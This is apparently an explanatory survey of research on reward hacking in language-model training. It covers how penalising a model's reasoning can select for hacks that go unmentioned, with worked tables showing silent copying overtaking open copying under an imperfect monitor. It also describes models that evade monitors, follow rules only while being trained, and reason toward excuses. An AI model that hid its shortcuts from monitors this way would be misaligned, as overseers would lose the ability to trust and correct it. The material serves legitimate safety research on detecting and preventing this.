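Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had already reported in March 2025 that penalising a model for writing about its hacks can teach it to hack without writing about them. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor can be useful early in training but fail to detect hacking later. Dragan and Popa cite this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

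### Expected reward under an imperfect monitor

Baum (2026) analyses the incentives behind this in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. An agent earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more on average, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around, when the agent should treat it as evidence of what the developers want.

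The 1,000-question example can illustrate this with invented numbers. A correct answer earns 1 and a flag from the monitor costs 0.5.

| What the model does | Correct | Flagged | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the guess and mentions it | 95% | 80% | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 |
| Copies the guess without mentioning it | 95% | 10% | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Reads the question | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |

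The penalty makes reading better than open copying, but silent copying is better than both. Suppose the model starts with 40% open copying, 10% silent copying and 50% reading, and each update multiplies the share of each behaviour by its expected reward divided by the average reward. The shares, in percent, then develop as follows:

| Updates | Open copying | Silent copying | Reading | Flagged responses |
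|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 33 |
| 5 | 8 | 24 | 67 | 9 |
| 10 | 1 | 39 | 60 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 68 | 32 | 7 |

The penalty works at first. Total copying, open and silent, falls from 50% to about 33% by the fifth update, because most of it was open. Then silent copying becomes the main kind, and by the twentieth update the model copies more than it did at the start. The number of flags keeps falling until about the tenth update, so it doesn't show when copying starts to rise again.

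Raising the penalty above 1.5 would make reading the question the best choice in this case. But real monitors also flag honest responses. If this one flagged 4% of the responses that read the question, the penalty would have to exceed 2.5. If training also lowered the detection rate for silent copying from 10% to 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 15, and at a detection rate of 4% no penalty would be large enough. Baum argues that more training can make an agent better at evading the monitor, and that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the incentive to evade it.

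Not grading the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem either. Baum argues that reward can favour *motivated reasoning*, in which the model reasons towards a convenient conclusion, even if no grader evaluates that reasoning. This is plausible because reinforcement learning strengthens the whole response. If reasoning that excuses a violation tends to lead to the violation, and the violation tends to get higher reward, training will reinforce both.

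Separate training in following safety rules may not prevent this. Baum points out that an agent that can recognise such training could learn to follow the rules only during it. The analysis shows what behaviour reward can favour, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in practice.

### Measuring which traits training selects

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for quantitatively describing the pressures in a training run that make an unwanted trait more common. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. They aim to replace qualitative arguments with measurements, so that developers can change whatever is causing a trait to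 spread.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, approach the same question with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of a trait in a response and T its average over the model's responses. Let ω be the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

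The first term is *selection*. It is positive when the update favours responses with the trait, even if the reward is not defined in terms of that trait. The second term is the change in the trait score of a given response. It is zero for anything a developer can score from the prompt and response alone, such as whether the answer matches the guess. It can be nonzero for a feature of the activations, because training can change the model's internal representation.

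In the first update of the invented example, the average reward is 0.71, so ω is 0.90/0.71 = 1.27 for silent copying and 0.55/0.71 = 0.775 for open copying. The covariance is 0.10 × 1.27 − 0.10 = 0.027 for silent copying and 0.40 × 0.775 − 0.40 = −0.09 for open copying. A developer who scored only "copies the guess" would see a combined drop of 6.3 percentage points. Scoring the two kinds separately would show from the first update that silent copying is growing.

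Soubki and colleagues note that selection cannot spread a trait that no response shows. The model in Google's run already left 11.2% of its hacks unmentioned, so selection under the penalty could favour silent hacks from the beginning.

To test the equation on a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 1,600 multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt contained a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They repeated the training with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. They then asked each of 512 other questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time, to see how often changing the hint changed the answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint by the end. The equation's estimates closely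 tracked this growing reliance on hints during training.

### Penalising the outcome instead

These results suggest leaving the reasoning alone and penalising only what the model does. Google's comparison supports part of this, because mentions of hacking held steady when the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. There is also evidence that outcome penalties can suppress the shortcut itself. Yang and colleagues nearly eliminated unnecessary web searches by penalising them, and Helff and colleagues kept their model from listing the trains by grading its rules on renamed puzzles.

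Both of those checks could distinguish the shortcut from the intended behaviour. The grader used by Soubki and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, regardless of the reasoning, so it could not make that distinction, at least when the hint was right. The models still learned to follow hints. In the 1,000-question example, a penalty for wrong answers would have the same weakness, because copying gives fewer wrong answers than reading.

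Baum's argument applies to any monitor that misses some violations, and a monitor that inspects only the finished work can miss them too. But an outcome penalty does not directly reward the model for leaving things out of its reasoning. If the model finds a hack that the outcome check misses, its chain of thought is therefore more likely to reveal it.

### Changing what the model trains on

A developer can also remove the incentive by changing the task. If a script replaces the guesses with random letters, copying them no longer helps, so the developer needs no monitor or penalty. Li and colleagues removed the incentive by shuffling the hints. But the developer has to know which part of the task makes the shortcut useful.

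Deleting examples of bad behaviour is less reliable. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied models trained to imitate a teacher model's responses. They examined three traits of a Gemini model: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the responses that showed an unwanted trait often did surprisingly little to remove the trait.

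For the last two, they found small sets of prompts where switching to a different teacher's responses removed the behaviour, but dropping the prompts did not. The remaining data must therefore have been able to transmit the trait, and the new responses seem to have counteracted it. They still don't know which examples or properties of the data carry the traits. This was imitation, not reinforcement learning, so it is indirect evidence about reward hacking, but it is a good reason to test the model after cleaning its data.

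Training on a wider range of tasks could even make some strategies more common. *Physics of RL* models how reinforcement learning might spread *reward-seeking*, the habit of reasoning about how to earn reward. In this model, the spread depends on whether reward-seeking initially earns more reward than task-specific skills, how quickly each improves with training, and how well each transfers to other tasks. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers at least as well as the specific skills, training on more varied tasks favours it.

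A developer who adds new tasks to dilute one loophole might then strengthen a general habit of looking for loopholes. This prediction comes from a deliberately simple model that assumes, for example, that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not improve the reward-seeking approach. Testing it would require experiments in which researchers measure or set the quantities in the model.

### Using a detector without rewarding silence

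Hu and colleagues propose a method, GRAFT, that still lets the model learn from responses the monitor flags, but confines what it learns from them to a separate set of parameters. The developer deletes those parameters after training. Because a flag leads to no penalty, the model gains no reward by avoiding one.

Deleting the parameters could prevent hacks that the monitor had missed as well as those it had flagged, while the model still learned the intended task. The monitor therefore does not need to catch every hack, though it must recognise some of them. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors.

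In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) guided training with a detector that uses a coding model's internal states rather than its wording. This reduced hacking and increased the share of successful, honest answers.

Developers can also try to restore the reasoning's usefulness directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This is measured by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For example, reasoning that cuts the entropy over four answers from 2 bits to 0.24 bits provides 1.76 bits of information.

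This objective uses neither labels nor a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three. The objective also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

The damage from penalising reasoning may therefore be at least partly reversible. But making hacks easier to see doesn't stop the model from using them, and informative reasoning doesn't always give the real reason for an answer. In the 1,000-question example, an invented argument for B predicts the answer B just as well as an admission that the user suggested it. A developer who used this training would still have to change the user's guess and check whether the answer changed too.
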